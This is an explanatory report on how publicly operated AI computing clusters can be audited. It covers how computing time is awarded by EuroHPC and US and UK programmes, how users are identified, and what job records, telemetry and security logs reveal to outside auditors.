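# Auditability and Transparency of Publicly Operated AI Computing Clusters

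## What it means for a public AI cluster to be auditable

A public AI cluster is a large set of linked computers, used for artificial intelligence work, that a public body owns, runs, or buys a guaranteed share of. Researchers use such clusters to train language models, study diseases and map air pollution, and small companies use them because commercial computing time is expensive. Governments have been adding them fast. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the think tank Center for a New American Security, counted 185 government-backed AI projects as of June 2026. Of these, 59 per cent were infrastructure, which covers data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give people time on them. The first quarter of 2026 brought more new infrastructure projects than all of 2024.

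A public AI cluster is auditable if someone other than the operator can reconstruct and check what it did from records they have reason to trust. Most of the difficulty is in getting records that meet this standard. On an ordinary cluster, the operator produces and stores nearly every record of what the machines did and can often edit them too, so an outsider who asks for the records has to rely on the operator's own account.

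### How a cluster works

Accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. A few of them share a server called a compute node. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 accelerators in 1,362 nodes, four to a node, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A fast network joins the nodes so that one program can run across hundreds of them as if on a single computer. This is called high-performance computing (HPC).

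A user logs in to a machine set aside for the purpose, prepares a program and submits it as a job. The job is in effect a request to run the program on, say, 64 accelerators for up to 12 hours and charge the time to the user's project. A program called the scheduler holds the request in a queue, starts the job when enough nodes are free, and writes a job record with the user, the project, the machines and the times. Usage is usually counted in accelerator-hours, each of which is one accelerator reserved for one hour, so this job could use up to 768. A user who reserves 64 accelerators and leaves them idle is charged the same as one who works them hard for the same time.

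In *High-Performance Computing Security*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a standard description of how a cluster's parts fit together, dividing the cluster into four zones (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024).

| Zone | What it holds | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals, machines for moving data in and out | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
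| Management | The scheduler, the configuration of the nodes, the logs of the whole system | Administrators; users can only send commands to the scheduler |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network between them | Users' jobs, once the scheduler starts them |
| Data storage | Fast shared file systems for running jobs, slower archives | Running jobs, and users through the access zone |

The management zone matters most for an audit because it receives the logs from the rest of the cluster. Its administrators can have broad powers. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on how the site is configured, "root", the unrestricted administrator's privilege, on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the HPC zones. Someone who holds it may therefore be able to change both what the cluster does and what its logs show.

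Some sites delete files from the fast file system once they pass a certain age, while archives keep data for decades. An auditor who arrives a year after a job ran may find the record of the job but not its input data or the model it produced.

### Who owns the cluster and who runs it

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, lists five ways governments provide computing power, from machines that the state owns and operates to vouchers for commercial services. For an auditor, three arrangements cover most cases, and they differ mainly in who holds the records.

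The state owns and runs some clusters. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology designed the ABCI series and operates it in its own data centre. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version, which has 6,128 GPUs in 766 nodes. Its scheduler can split a node into eight parts, so that several jobs share it with one GPU each. An auditor there would deal with a single institution for the building, the scheduler and the logs.

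Elsewhere, the state pays for a cluster that a university or laboratory hosts. The UK's science ministry funds Isambard-AI, a £225 million University of Bristol facility that the university's supercomputing centre built and runs. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that the centre has about 35 staff and that close to 4,000 people used the machine in its first year. Under this kind of arrangement, the funder sees what the hosting agreement entitles it to see. This contract between the funders and the body that hosts or operates the machine sets out operation, access and reporting.

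In the remaining arrangement, private companies build the machines and the state buys time on them or pays part of the price for users. India's government gives start-ups and researchers a discount on infrastructure that private firms have built, but does not pay for the GPUs themselves, The Indian Express explains in *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. By August 2026 the government had approved 15 providers and sanctioned about 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those 15 companies presumably hold the records of who ran what, and an auditor would have to get them from each.

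Some clusters do not fit a single heading. Lux belongs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, but the chip company AMD helped pay for it. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to a federal science programme and the rest are for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large clusters with public and private backers, would be similarly mixed.

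"Locally controlled" instead means that the operator is a US state, a region or a university rather than a national agency. KPCW's *University of Utah's 'AI supercomputer' debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026) reports that a university centre runs Utah's Redtail for universities, state organisations and businesses, and that the state legislature gave $15 million of an estimated $50 million, with philanthropists and other public sources giving the rest. New York has Empire AI, a consortium of the state, its universities and private donors. The governor announced its new machine at Buffalo in a release carried by EIN Presswire, *Expanding Access to Academic Research*. California has so far only studied a cluster, called CalCompute, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025).

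Local control adds people who are entitled to answers, such as a state legislature, a donor or a university's governing board, but it does not determine who gets the computing time. Georgia Tech houses Nexus in Atlanta, yet at least 90 per cent of the machine's capacity goes to researchers across the country through peer review, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. A local audit could confirm that Nexus ran properly but find little evidence of why most of its users were given access.

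### Auditability, transparency and control

Transparency means making information about a facility available to people outside it, whether or not anyone checks it. The Indian figures show how far that falls short of auditability. Providers had brought more than 45,000 GPUs into the common pool by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Running continuously, 45,000 GPUs supply 1.08 million GPU-hours a day, so the 9.3 million hours that the government had sanctioned equal less than nine days of the pool's output. There may be a good explanation for the gap. Providers joined gradually, they may sell the rest of their time to paying customers, and computing time for state-supported foundation models may be counted separately. Nobody can tell from the two public totals which explanation is right.

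A cluster can also be auditable without being at all transparent. A national audit office, for example, might go through every log of a defence laboratory's cluster and publish nothing.

A state can control a cluster, in the sense of deciding what it does, while outsiders have little to check. Even a minister with the authority to order a project off a machine may have no means of confirming that it has gone. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, separates control from auditability in its definition of public AI infrastructure. It lists auditable and transparent systems among the "public attributes", next to openness, and treats public control as a separate requirement. It rates public supercomputers as having moderate to high public control, but calls their public attributes "unclear" unless someone sets specific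 conditions for access.

Auditability does not guarantee good decisions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that a cryptographic audit trail for software that helps assess grant applications helps people see and contest the process, but does not make the outcome non-discriminatory or the human reviewers competent. Similarly, a cluster's records could prove that its director gave all the computing time to friends.

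### What an auditor would ask

An invented example makes the questions easier to handle. Suppose a public cluster has 5,000 accelerators, slightly fewer than Isambard-AI. In a 30-day month its capacity is

5,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 30 days = 3,600,000 accelerator-hours.

This is a ceiling, and real machines deliver less. Lux's roughly 500 nodes would provide about 4.4 million node-hours a year if they ran continuously, but 3.5 million are on offer. The difference presumably covers maintenance, faults and time that the laboratory keeps for itself. One per cent of the hypothetical cluster's monthly capacity is 36,000 accelerator-hours, equivalent to 50 accelerators running all month. Rounding in an annual report could easily hide that amount, which is nearly as much as the average Indian project in the figures above received (about 39,000). An auditor would need to find out five things.

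1. *Who received computing time, and why?* Each award should lead back to an application, a rule and a decision. People disagree about the right rule. In Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, one research executive warns that first come, first served favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals, while a consultant wants the GPUs concentrated on a few deserving players. The auditor need not take sides, and only has to establish which rule the operator announced and whether it kept to it.

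2. *Who logged in?* The professor who won the award may not be the person at the keyboard. Colleagues lend each other accounts, and Guo and colleagues name password guessing and the hijacking of users' sessions among the threats to the access zone.

3. *What ran, and how large was it?* A job record gives the number of accelerators and the hours. It does not establish that the program was the climate model in the application. A job on 500 accelerators for ten days takes 120,000 accelerator-hours, or 3.3 per cent of the month, and the auditor would want to know what it was for.

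4. *Did the money and the energy go where the operator claimed?* The University of Bristol puts the extra energy for cooling Isambard-AI at about 6 per cent of what the computer itself uses, and describes all of its power as renewable. To check claims like these an auditor needs meter readings for the whole site and for the computing equipment separately, as well as the supply contracts.

5. *Did administrators alter anything?* The other answers hang on this one. If somebody with root could have rewritten the job records without leaving a trace, the account of who used the 3.6 million hours is only as good as that person's word.

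People who want to know how a public cluster is used need very different levels of detail. An operator uses job records every day to charge projects and find faults. A funder wants to know that its share of the machine reached the people it meant to help, and for the federal programme on Lux that share is half of the node-hours. An auditor, perhaps a national audit office or a firm hired by the funder, has to test the underlying records and so needs material that nobody would publish. For example, one project on Isambard-AI works with sensitive blood-test data from the National Health Service, and even a list of its file names could reveal confidential information. A regulator is more likely to care about particular jobs, such as a training run above a legal size threshold or one that used patient records without permission. For the public, totals by institution and purpose may well be enough,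 provided that someone independent has checked them against the logs.

### Why public computing should be accountable, and why ownership is not enough

The simplest argument for accountability is that computing time is scarce and expensive. Every call for time on Isambard-AI so far has been oversubscribed, so giving hours to one project means denying them to another. The machine's chips alone cost about £136 million, at roughly £25,000 each, excluding the building and electricity.

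Davies and Vipra warn that a company can train a model on a public machine and keep all the value, a risk they call value capture. They argue that clusters built for AI need robust accountability mechanisms, and they recommend that independent bodies manage the clusters and allocate time by published criteria. Sieker and colleagues would attach conditions to public investment in computing so that the limited supply serves public ends such as openness. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, goes further on enforcement, proposing that public facilities publish their utilisation, energy and water use, and that governments tie the renewal of a programme to independent review. All of these proposals need records that someone other than the operator can check, because conditions on use have little effect if nobody can tell whether users met them.

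The evidence suggests that public ownership does not by itself make a cluster auditable. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a comparison of how countries govern AI, found that governments are more willing to set expectations for others than to accept equivalent scrutiny of their own AI systems. It covers public-sector AI in general, so it bears on clusters only indirectly. More directly, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025), a survey of public computing programmes around the world, noted that public details about New York's Empire AI remained limited, although the state had set it up for the public good. Public ownership does not guarantee independent measurements either, since the tools that measure a cluster's temperature and power commonly come from the vendor, as Guo and colleagues point out.

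The objection is a sound reason not to rely on ownership, but it doesn't weaken the case for accountability. Sieker and colleagues hold that public infrastructure need not belong to the state as long as it is under public control. A government that only rents time can still require its suppliers to keep job records and open them to an auditor, though it has less leverage than an owner would. Davies and Vipra warn that buying from the market gives public bodies less control over the infrastructure and how it is used, so a government in India's position would have to write the auditor's access into the contract before the first job runs.

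## How computing time is awarded and users are identified

The records an auditor needs begin when somebody applies for computing time, before any job runs. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, publishes enough about its procedure for an outsider to follow most of the steps in an application. According to *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026), its machines opened to users in December 2021, and by January 2026 it had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects. Many of the nodes hold four GPUs, so a node-hour on them equals four GPU-hours. EuroHPC also runs AI Factories, centres built around AI-optimised supercomputers, where users can get computing time, training and technical help.

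### From the call to the award

A hypothetical company in Porto wants to adapt a language model for use in Portuguese courts. It can apply for free computing time under the AI Factories' industrial innovation calls, which are open only to companies. According to EuroHPC JU, universities and public authorities use a separate call for science and collaborative EU projects. The company's application would leave roughly the following records.

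| Step | Record | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Online form and project plan | The applicant, EuroHPC and the reviewers |
| Technical review | A judgement on whether the program suits the machine | EuroHPC, the computing centre and the applicant |
| Scientific review, for some calls | Reviewers' scores and comments | EuroHPC, the reviewers and the applicant |
| Award | A decision, sometimes a public project page | Partly public |
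| Account creation | Names of the users and the project they belong to | The computing centre and whoever runs the login system |
| Use | Job records | The computing centre; users see their own |
| Final report | The user's account of the results | EuroHPC |

The more computing time the company requests, the more closely its plans are examined. For a small trial, it sends a brief application, and EuroHPC checks eligibility and technical fit within two working days, taking applicants in order of arrival (EuroHPC JU, *Playground Access to AI factories*, 2025). Fast Lane access offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days, also in order of arrival (EuroHPC JU, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*). Larger requests fall under Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories Access Calls*). For these, the company must wait for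 one of two cut-off dates each month and pass an evaluation.

Scientists wait longer for a decision. EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), an overview of all access routes, states that peer review takes one month for AI projects, four months for ordinary large projects and six months for the largest.

Faster award procedures leave auditors with less evidence. A six-month peer review produces scores and written opinions, which an auditor can later use to examine whether the winners deserved their awards. In the fast modes, nobody compares the Porto company with its competitors, and it got the time only because it was eligible and applied early. To check that, an auditor needs the time stamps of all applications, including the refused ones. The stakes for each award are low, since 50,000 GPU-hours over three months amount to about 23 GPUs running continuously. But a company that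 preferred to avoid evaluation could return every few months for another allocation just below the limit, or apply through a sister company. To detect this, an auditor needs a list of awards that identifies the legal entity behind each one.

Applicants to a 2024 call for AI and data-intensive projects, one of the calls with a fuller review, had to submit a form and a document describing the project's scope and plan. EuroHPC JU (2024) warned that it would reject proposals that did not follow the latest version of the document. The plan matters to an auditor because it states what the computing time is for. According to Karasek's *EuroHPC JU Access Calls*, representatives of the computing centre and technical reviewers decide whether a project is feasible on the machine. Scientific experts then assess its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality and efficiency of the plan.

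An Access Resource Committee of independent experts helps to assign reviewers, rank proposals and allocate computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* lists the members of the committee's bureau by field, so anyone can compare their employers with the list of winners. The two seats for social sciences and humanities, a field that includes linguistics, were vacant in the autumn of 2026, even though the committee helps to allocate time for language models. EuroHPC JU's *News* reports that the bureau first met as part of a formally established committee on 18 September 2026. A separate AI Factory Industrial Innovation Group selects projects for the industrial AI modes.

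The Governing Board sits above these groups and has one representative each from the European Commission and every participating country. It formally approves the winners of the larger scientific calls. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists such decisions for ordinary large projects in July 2026 and for extreme-scale ones in November.

### What EuroHPC publishes, and what users report

EuroHPC publishes web pages about some winning projects. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes an award to an Italian company, Ingegneria Informatica, for a language model focused on Italian and other European languages. It gives the amount (300,000 node-hours), the machine (Leonardo, in Italy), the period (two months from October 2025), the principal investigator and a description of the project. An outsider can calculate that the company could keep about 205 nodes running continuously for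 those two months. EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT* records an award of 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Spain over the year to April 2025, or about 250 nodes running all year.

The Italian entry names Leonardo as the machine, but the company says in its own description that its time on Leonardo is nearly used up and that it plans to continue on MareNostrum, which has newer chips. EuroHPC may have offered a different machine from the one the company wanted, or someone may have filled in the wrong field. The job records at the two centres would quickly resolve the discrepancy, but the public page cannot, because it lists the time awarded and not the time used.

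Many awards may have no public page. In September 2026, EuroHPC JU's public project list had 475 entries, about a fifth of the number of projects it had reported eight months earlier. The gap could have a harmless explanation, such as small test allocations not being listed. Still, the public pages would not add up to the 145 million node-hours, so a reader could not use the total to tell whether a large award was missing.

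When their computing time ends, AI Factory users must submit a report. They also agree to acknowledge the machine in publications and to contribute to events that spread their results. These duties help EuroHPC show what taxpayers got for their money, but the report is weak evidence of how the machine was used because the user writes it. An auditor would learn more by comparing the report with the original plan and the job records. For example, if the Porto company had requested time to adapt a legal model and reported doing so, but had run most of its jobs with another project's software, only the comparison would reveal the discrepancy.

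### American and British programmes

The American programmes also adjust the scrutiny to the size of the request. INCITE, which the US Department of Energy runs, awards time on the biggest machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories in a yearly competition. Panels of scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and the computing centres check whether its software is ready for machines of that size. INCITE publishes the winning projects and the hours each received, and projects must report on their progress. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation programme for university supercomputers, asks for little more than a short description for a small allocation and sends the largest requests to a review panel. ACCESS keeps a public list of current projects.

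The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, combines government machines with computing time and services contributed by companies. Its use is harder to account for because the records are spread across many providers. An outsider can see from its list of projects who was awarded time, but would have to go to each provider to check how they used it, much as in India.

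In Britain, Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing time for which the government and its research funding agency invite applications. Every call is oversubscribed, so rejected applications matter as much as successful ones. An auditor needs the scores of both groups to check whether the operator judged them by the same criteria, which even a complete list of successful applications would not show.

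### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

A single large award is a good test of how much an outsider can learn. In February 2026 the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that one winner would receive up to 2.5 per cent of overall EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, on one or more AI-optimised machines. A private company had to lead each bid and show that it had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*.

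On 19 June, the European Commission named EUROPA the winner in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. The announcement does not name the machine or the consortium's other members, or give the number of computing hours, the number of bids or the scores.

It is possible to estimate the hours, but not very well. Axner counted 30,324 GPUs in EuroHPC's working machines in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. A year has 8,760 hours, so 2.5 per cent comes to

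30,324 × 8,760 × 0.025 ≈ 6.6 million GPU-hours

for the working machines alone, and

57,428 × 8,760 × 0.025 ≈ 12.6 million GPU-hours

if the new ones count too. National governments keep part of the time on these machines. If "overall capacity" means only the time that EuroHPC itself gives out, and if that is about half, the two estimates fall to 3.3 and 6.3 million. The phrase "up to" means that the real award could be smaller still. Different GPUs also do different amounts of work in an hour, so even the exact number of hours would mean little without the name of the machine. An outsider who wanted to check whether EUROPA had received more than its prize would therefore not know what number to check against.

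In the Commission's defence, the hours and the machine may not have been settled by June, but more was published about an earlier competition. For the Large AI Grand Challenge, whose winners the Commission announced in 2024, the website of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI reported 94 proposals and four winners, who would share €1 million and 8 million hours on LUMI and Leonardo over 12 months. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* adds that the organisers later gave 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 to Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company whose proposal had come fifth. An auditor might query this late addition, and the public can see how many hours it involved, on which machine, and where the company ranked. The Commission could publish the same details for EUROPA without revealing anything about how the model works.

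### Time awarded outside the open calls

Since 2022 EuroHPC has been able to give computing time, free and without a competitive call, to initiatives considered strategic for the EU. The main beneficiary has been Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital replica of the planet to study natural processes and human activities. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) shows how the process went.

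On 1 October 2024, the Destination Earth project asked EuroHPC for computing time. EuroHPC's executive director considered whether the request was relevant, and the Commission agreed that the project was strategic. The director then assessed the technical side, and the Governing Board endorsed the result on 27 November. The project received 5 per cent of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines until the end of 2026, including JUPITER in Germany once it opened. EuroHPC can reduce the amount if the project does not use it.

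Destination Earth could, however, have up to 10 per cent of EuroHPC's time on a machine. The decision describes the 5 per cent as half of what the rules allow for strategic initiatives, and lets the project use the other half until another such initiative qualifies.

There is a reasonable case for this kind of discretion, because a project that has to produce simulations every year cannot plan around a competition it might lose each spring. But discretion also means that nobody has to ask whether another project would have used the same hours better, and renewal can become a habit. The Governing Board endorsed access for Destination Earth again in October 2026, for 2027 and 2028. To judge whether the project still deserves its share, an auditor would need the director's assessments and records of how much of its earlier time the project used.

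In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project developing open language models for European languages, announced that it was the first AI project to receive strategic access, with over 10 million GPU-hours on four machines. This award is in the same range as the estimates for EUROPA, but it was made without a public contest.

Companies receive a milder form of preference. EuroHPC JU (2025) sets aside up to 30 per cent of its share of access time for industrial AI innovation and gives priority within that portion to certain winners of the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a funding programme for start-ups. Their applications pass without further evaluation. EuroHPC in effect relies on another body's judgement, so the reasons for the award are in that body's files. The Accelerator's reviewers presumably assessed the business, not whether the company needed 100,000 GPU-hours.

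An award made without a competition is not necessarily harder to check. Destination Earth received its computing time this way, and outsiders can find out who requested the time and when, who approved it, on what conditions, and what percentage was awarded on each machine. They know less about EUROPA, which won an open competition.

### Access to the gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories will bring more money and more private control. According to EuroHPC's overview, each is expected to have over 100,000 advanced AI processors and cost €4 billion to €5 billion. Article 12b of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out the rules for getting computing time on them.

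The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or commit to buying computing time of equivalent value. The participating countries have to contribute at least as much as the EU, and a consortium with private members covers the rest. Access time is proportional to funding, so if the EU pays the full 17 per cent for a gigafactory with 100,000 processors, it gets the equivalent of 17,000 processors running all year, or about 149 million accelerator-hours.

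Paragraph 14 lets EuroHPC's Governing Board set the conditions for the EU's time, with specific rules for strategic projects and for security-related ones. Paragraph 15 limits that freedom. Users must be in a member state or an associated country, and the time must be free for:

- public bodies;
- industrial users whose research and innovation is funded by certain EU programmes, or has won a Seal of Excellence, a quality label for EU funding proposals;
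- small and medium-sized companies and scale-ups, for their private innovation.

A large company working on its own product is not on the list, so the Board could charge it. The Board must also reserve resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, which get priority in the queue. Paragraph 11 allows free computing time for projects building open frontier models if they win an EU-wide competition.

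Paragraph 16 requires the Board to monitor how the EU's computing time is divided among types of users and to correct any significant imbalance between their shares and demand. This duty to examine who benefits is unusually direct, but it has some gaps.

Paragraph 16 is unclear about which groups of users to compare. It refers to the types of users in point (a) of paragraph 15, but point (a) distinguishes users only by where they live or are established. Point (b) divides them into public bodies, industry and small companies. On a literal reading, the Board might monitor whether Portugal gets its share but not whether small companies do. The purpose of the rule suggests that the Board should monitor both.

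A list of awards also doesn't show demand. Suppose that small companies and universities each receive 50 million hours, but the companies had asked for 200 million and the universities for 60 million. The awards are equal, but the companies received a quarter of what they requested and the universities five-sixths. The Board would need records of failed applications to see this difference. Even those records would measure demand imperfectly, because applicants may inflate their requests and discouraged companies may never apply.

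The duty also covers only the EU's share of computing time. If the EU contributes 17 per cent and the participating countries only match it, about two-thirds of the machine's time falls outside both public shares. Paragraph 16 does not require anyone to monitor how the consortium divides that time, although some access agreements with entities from outside the EU need approval from a public governance body.

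The regulation requires each hosting entity to submit a yearly audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time, but paragraphs 14 to 16 do not require the Board to publish the shares it monitors. These rules are still untested. One part of EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) closed on 3 December 2026, and the other is open until 4 February 2027. The contracts could still fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring the consortium to report all of its computing time in the same categories.

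### Checking who the user is

After an award, the computing centre has to set up accounts for the people working on the project. It starts with identity proofing, which establishes that an applicant is a real and identifiable person, for instance from an official document or through an employer. The centre can then give each person an account tied to the project. Someone who works on two projects logs in separately for each, and the scheduler charges every job to the right award. If the centre closes the account when the project ends, the person cannot keep using an expired award. The centre's records then connect a job to an account, the account to a person and a project, and the project to the application that justified it. If any of these links is missing, an auditor cannot determine why the job was run.

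Many centres identify users partly through federated login. The user signs in with the username and password of a home organisation, such as a university, which confirms to the computing centre that the user is a member. The centre never sees the password. It relies on the university's own checks, so if the university is slow to close the accounts of former staff, they may still be able to log in to the centre. The login record is also split between the university and the centre, and an auditor may have the right to inspect only one part.

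EuroHPC's machines used to have separate access procedures. *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) describes a single point of access to several of them, which opened on 15 April 2026, initially for new projects. The AI Factories are to follow in later releases. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) describes a planned federated identity that each user would have across all the AI and HPC machines, based on eIDAS, the EU's legal framework for electronic identification. It could draw on a register of small companies or on the EU's digital identity wallet. Because a company would have the same identity at every centre, repeated applications just under the Fast Lane limit would be much easier to find. The system would also create a central record of who uses which machine, and that record would need protection.

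Some checks are much simpler. In 2025, ACCESS decided to limit new allocation requests to people with a verified email address at an organisation, and to audit recent requests, according to its *September 2025 Quarterly Meeting Notes and Summary* (2025). Such an address shows that someone controls a mailbox at, say, a university, but not whether that person is a professor or a first-year student, or who else will use the time.

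Commercial cloud companies usually ask for less, and a customer with a valid means of payment can often start work without explaining its purpose. Governments have considered applying "know your customer" rules to these companies, similar to those for banks. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as their names, addresses and means of payment. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

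A public cluster has an advantage over a cloud company under such a rule, since its users have to describe their plans before they get an account. The reporting requirement would add little at EuroHPC for a project like EUROPA, because the intended model size was already a condition of the competition. The public cluster may be weaker at identifying owners. A bank's checks normally cover the people who ultimately own or control a company, whereas a researcher's login shows only where the researcher works. If a foreign competitor had bought our company in Porto the month before, verifying an employee and a Portuguese address would not reveal the sale. An operator could close much of this gap by asking companies to declare their owners when they apply and to report any change during the award.

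## What the cluster records about its use

Once the company in Porto has its accounts and submits a first job, the cluster starts producing its own records. The scheduler writes a job record, which the operator uses to charge the project. Sensors in the nodes regularly measure things like power draw and memory use, and engineers use this telemetry to find faults. The operating systems keep security logs of logins and administrators' actions so the security team can trace an intruder. Nobody designed these records for an outside auditor, and each leaves out something an auditor would want to know.

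### Job records

Many of the world's large clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler whose accounting database keeps an entry for every job. Suppose somebody reserves 1,000 of the invented cluster's 5,000 accelerators, in 250 nodes, for 30 days. The main fields of the entry would look roughly like this.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | 730214 | Which entry to look for in other logs |
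| User and account | mferreira, legal-pt | Who submitted the job and which award pays for it |
| Job name | finetune_03 | Very little, because the user makes it up |
| Submit, start and end | 30 May 09:12, 1 June 00:00, 1 July 00:00 | How long the job waited and ran |
| Allocated resources | 250 nodes, 1,000 GPUs | The size of the reservation |
| Node list | gpu[0001-0250] | Which machines' telemetry belongs to the job |
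| State and exit code | COMPLETED, 0:0 | Whether the program ended normally |
| Working directory | /scratch/legal-pt | Where to look for files, if they still exist |

The reservation comes to 1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 accelerator-hours, a fifth of what the cluster can supply in a month.

Most centres stop a job after a day or a few days so that other users get a turn. A month-long training run therefore has to save its progress and restart as a new job each time, which leaves perhaps 15 or 30 entries in the database. An auditor who searches only for single huge jobs would miss the run, so the audit has to add up each project's jobs.

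Slurm's accounting also leaves out GPUs unless an administrator adds them, though it tracks processors, memory and nodes by default. If the cluster allocates whole nodes, the auditor can multiply the number of nodes by four to get the number of GPUs. On a Slurm cluster that split nodes among several jobs, as ABCI 3.0 can, the auditor would have to guess each job's GPU count from its share of the processor cores.

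More importantly, none of these fields shows what the program did. Slurm can store the job script, the short file of commands that starts the job, but only if the site enables this. An auditor might see from the script that the job launched a Python program called train.py and where the program looked for its data. But the user may have rewritten train.py since then, so even the script can't prove what the program did.

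Open XDMoD, free software from the University at Buffalo, turns a scheduler's job records into usage reports. It converts the records to a common format, uses lists from the centre to match each account with a person, a research group and a department, and calculates totals by day, month, quarter and year. A centre's director can then look up how many GPU-hours each department used last year, or how long jobs above a certain size had to wait.

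Such a report may be nearly enough for a funder that wants to know whether its share of the machine reached the right people, but the centre itself compiles the lists behind it. If they place a professor's spin-off company under the physics department, the report will overstate physics use and understate business use. Reports made in good faith can also differ, because one may credit a job to the month in which it ended and another may spread it over the days on which it ran. A sensible test is to add up the raw entries for one month independently and compare the total with the published figure. A match shows that the software added the entries correctly, but not that the database still contained every job when the import began.

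### Telemetry

A job record covers what a user reserved. Whether the accelerators then did any work is a matter for telemetry.

HPC sites have long monitored their nodes with tools such as the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS), which Sandia National Laboratories helped to develop, and TACC Stats, from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both run a small program on each node that reads counters for processor use, memory, network traffic and file access. Sites often set LDMS to sample at intervals between one second and one minute. TACC Stats traditionally takes a reading when a job starts, every ten minutes while it runs, and when it ends. For GPUs, Nvidia supplies a management library, NVML, that other programs can query.

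Monitoring takes a little computing time from users' programs, and small delays add up on a cluster. The nodes in a parallel job have to wait for one another at each step, so an interruption on one of 250 nodes can hold up the other 249. Monitoring tools therefore read counters that the hardware keeps anyway. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, polled nine NVML counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory in use, and report no measurable slowdown. Profilers, which examine the individual routines that a GPU runs, give much more detail but slow programs far more. Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent for one such method. At that rate, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours, so no operator could leave a profiler running on every job.

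The sampling interval determines both the amount of data and what an auditor can learn from it. Taking nine readings from each of 5,000 accelerators every second produces about 117 billion readings in a 30-day month, while taking them every ten minutes produces fewer than 200 million. Readings every ten minutes can reveal that a project reserved 64 GPUs and left them idle for a week, but they are too infrequent to show the pattern of steps in a training run, since each step may last a few seconds or less.

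Telemetry normally records a machine name and a time but no user or project, so someone has to join it to the job records. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), which describes a fault-finding system, shows how this can work minute by minute. The system uses Slurm's start and end times to divide each node's timeline into segments. A new segment begins when the main job on the node changes, when the set of active jobs changes, or when more than two minutes of telemetry are missing. The system then compares nodes working on the same job, because running hotter than the other nodes is a stronger sign of a fault than a high temperature alone.

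Changes in power draw are harder to attribute on shared nodes. If two jobs run on a node and its power draw jumps, the reading alone does not show which job caused it. *INSIGHT-HPC* scores each candidate job on four signals, including whether the jump began when the job did and whether the job's other nodes behaved the same way. The scores identify the job that probably caused the jump, which is enough for an engineer looking for a faulty machine, but an auditor would need more evidence to accuse a user of something.

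The MIT Supercloud, MIT's research cluster, shows how much a site can collect. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss et al., 2021) describes logs of processor and GPU use by job, memory use and file activity, along with physical monitoring data. Together with the scheduler's log, these records total more than 2 terabytes.

### Security logs

Security logs record successful and failed logins, new accounts, commands that require administrator privileges, and configuration changes. They are most useful for checking whether administrators altered anything.

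Logging everything can overwhelm the logging system of a cluster with thousands of nodes. The most specific advice on what to log comes from NIST, which has adapted its general catalogue of security controls to HPC. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) ranks the four zones of a cluster by how detailed their logs should be, from the management zone (most detailed) through the access and data storage zones to the computing zone (least).

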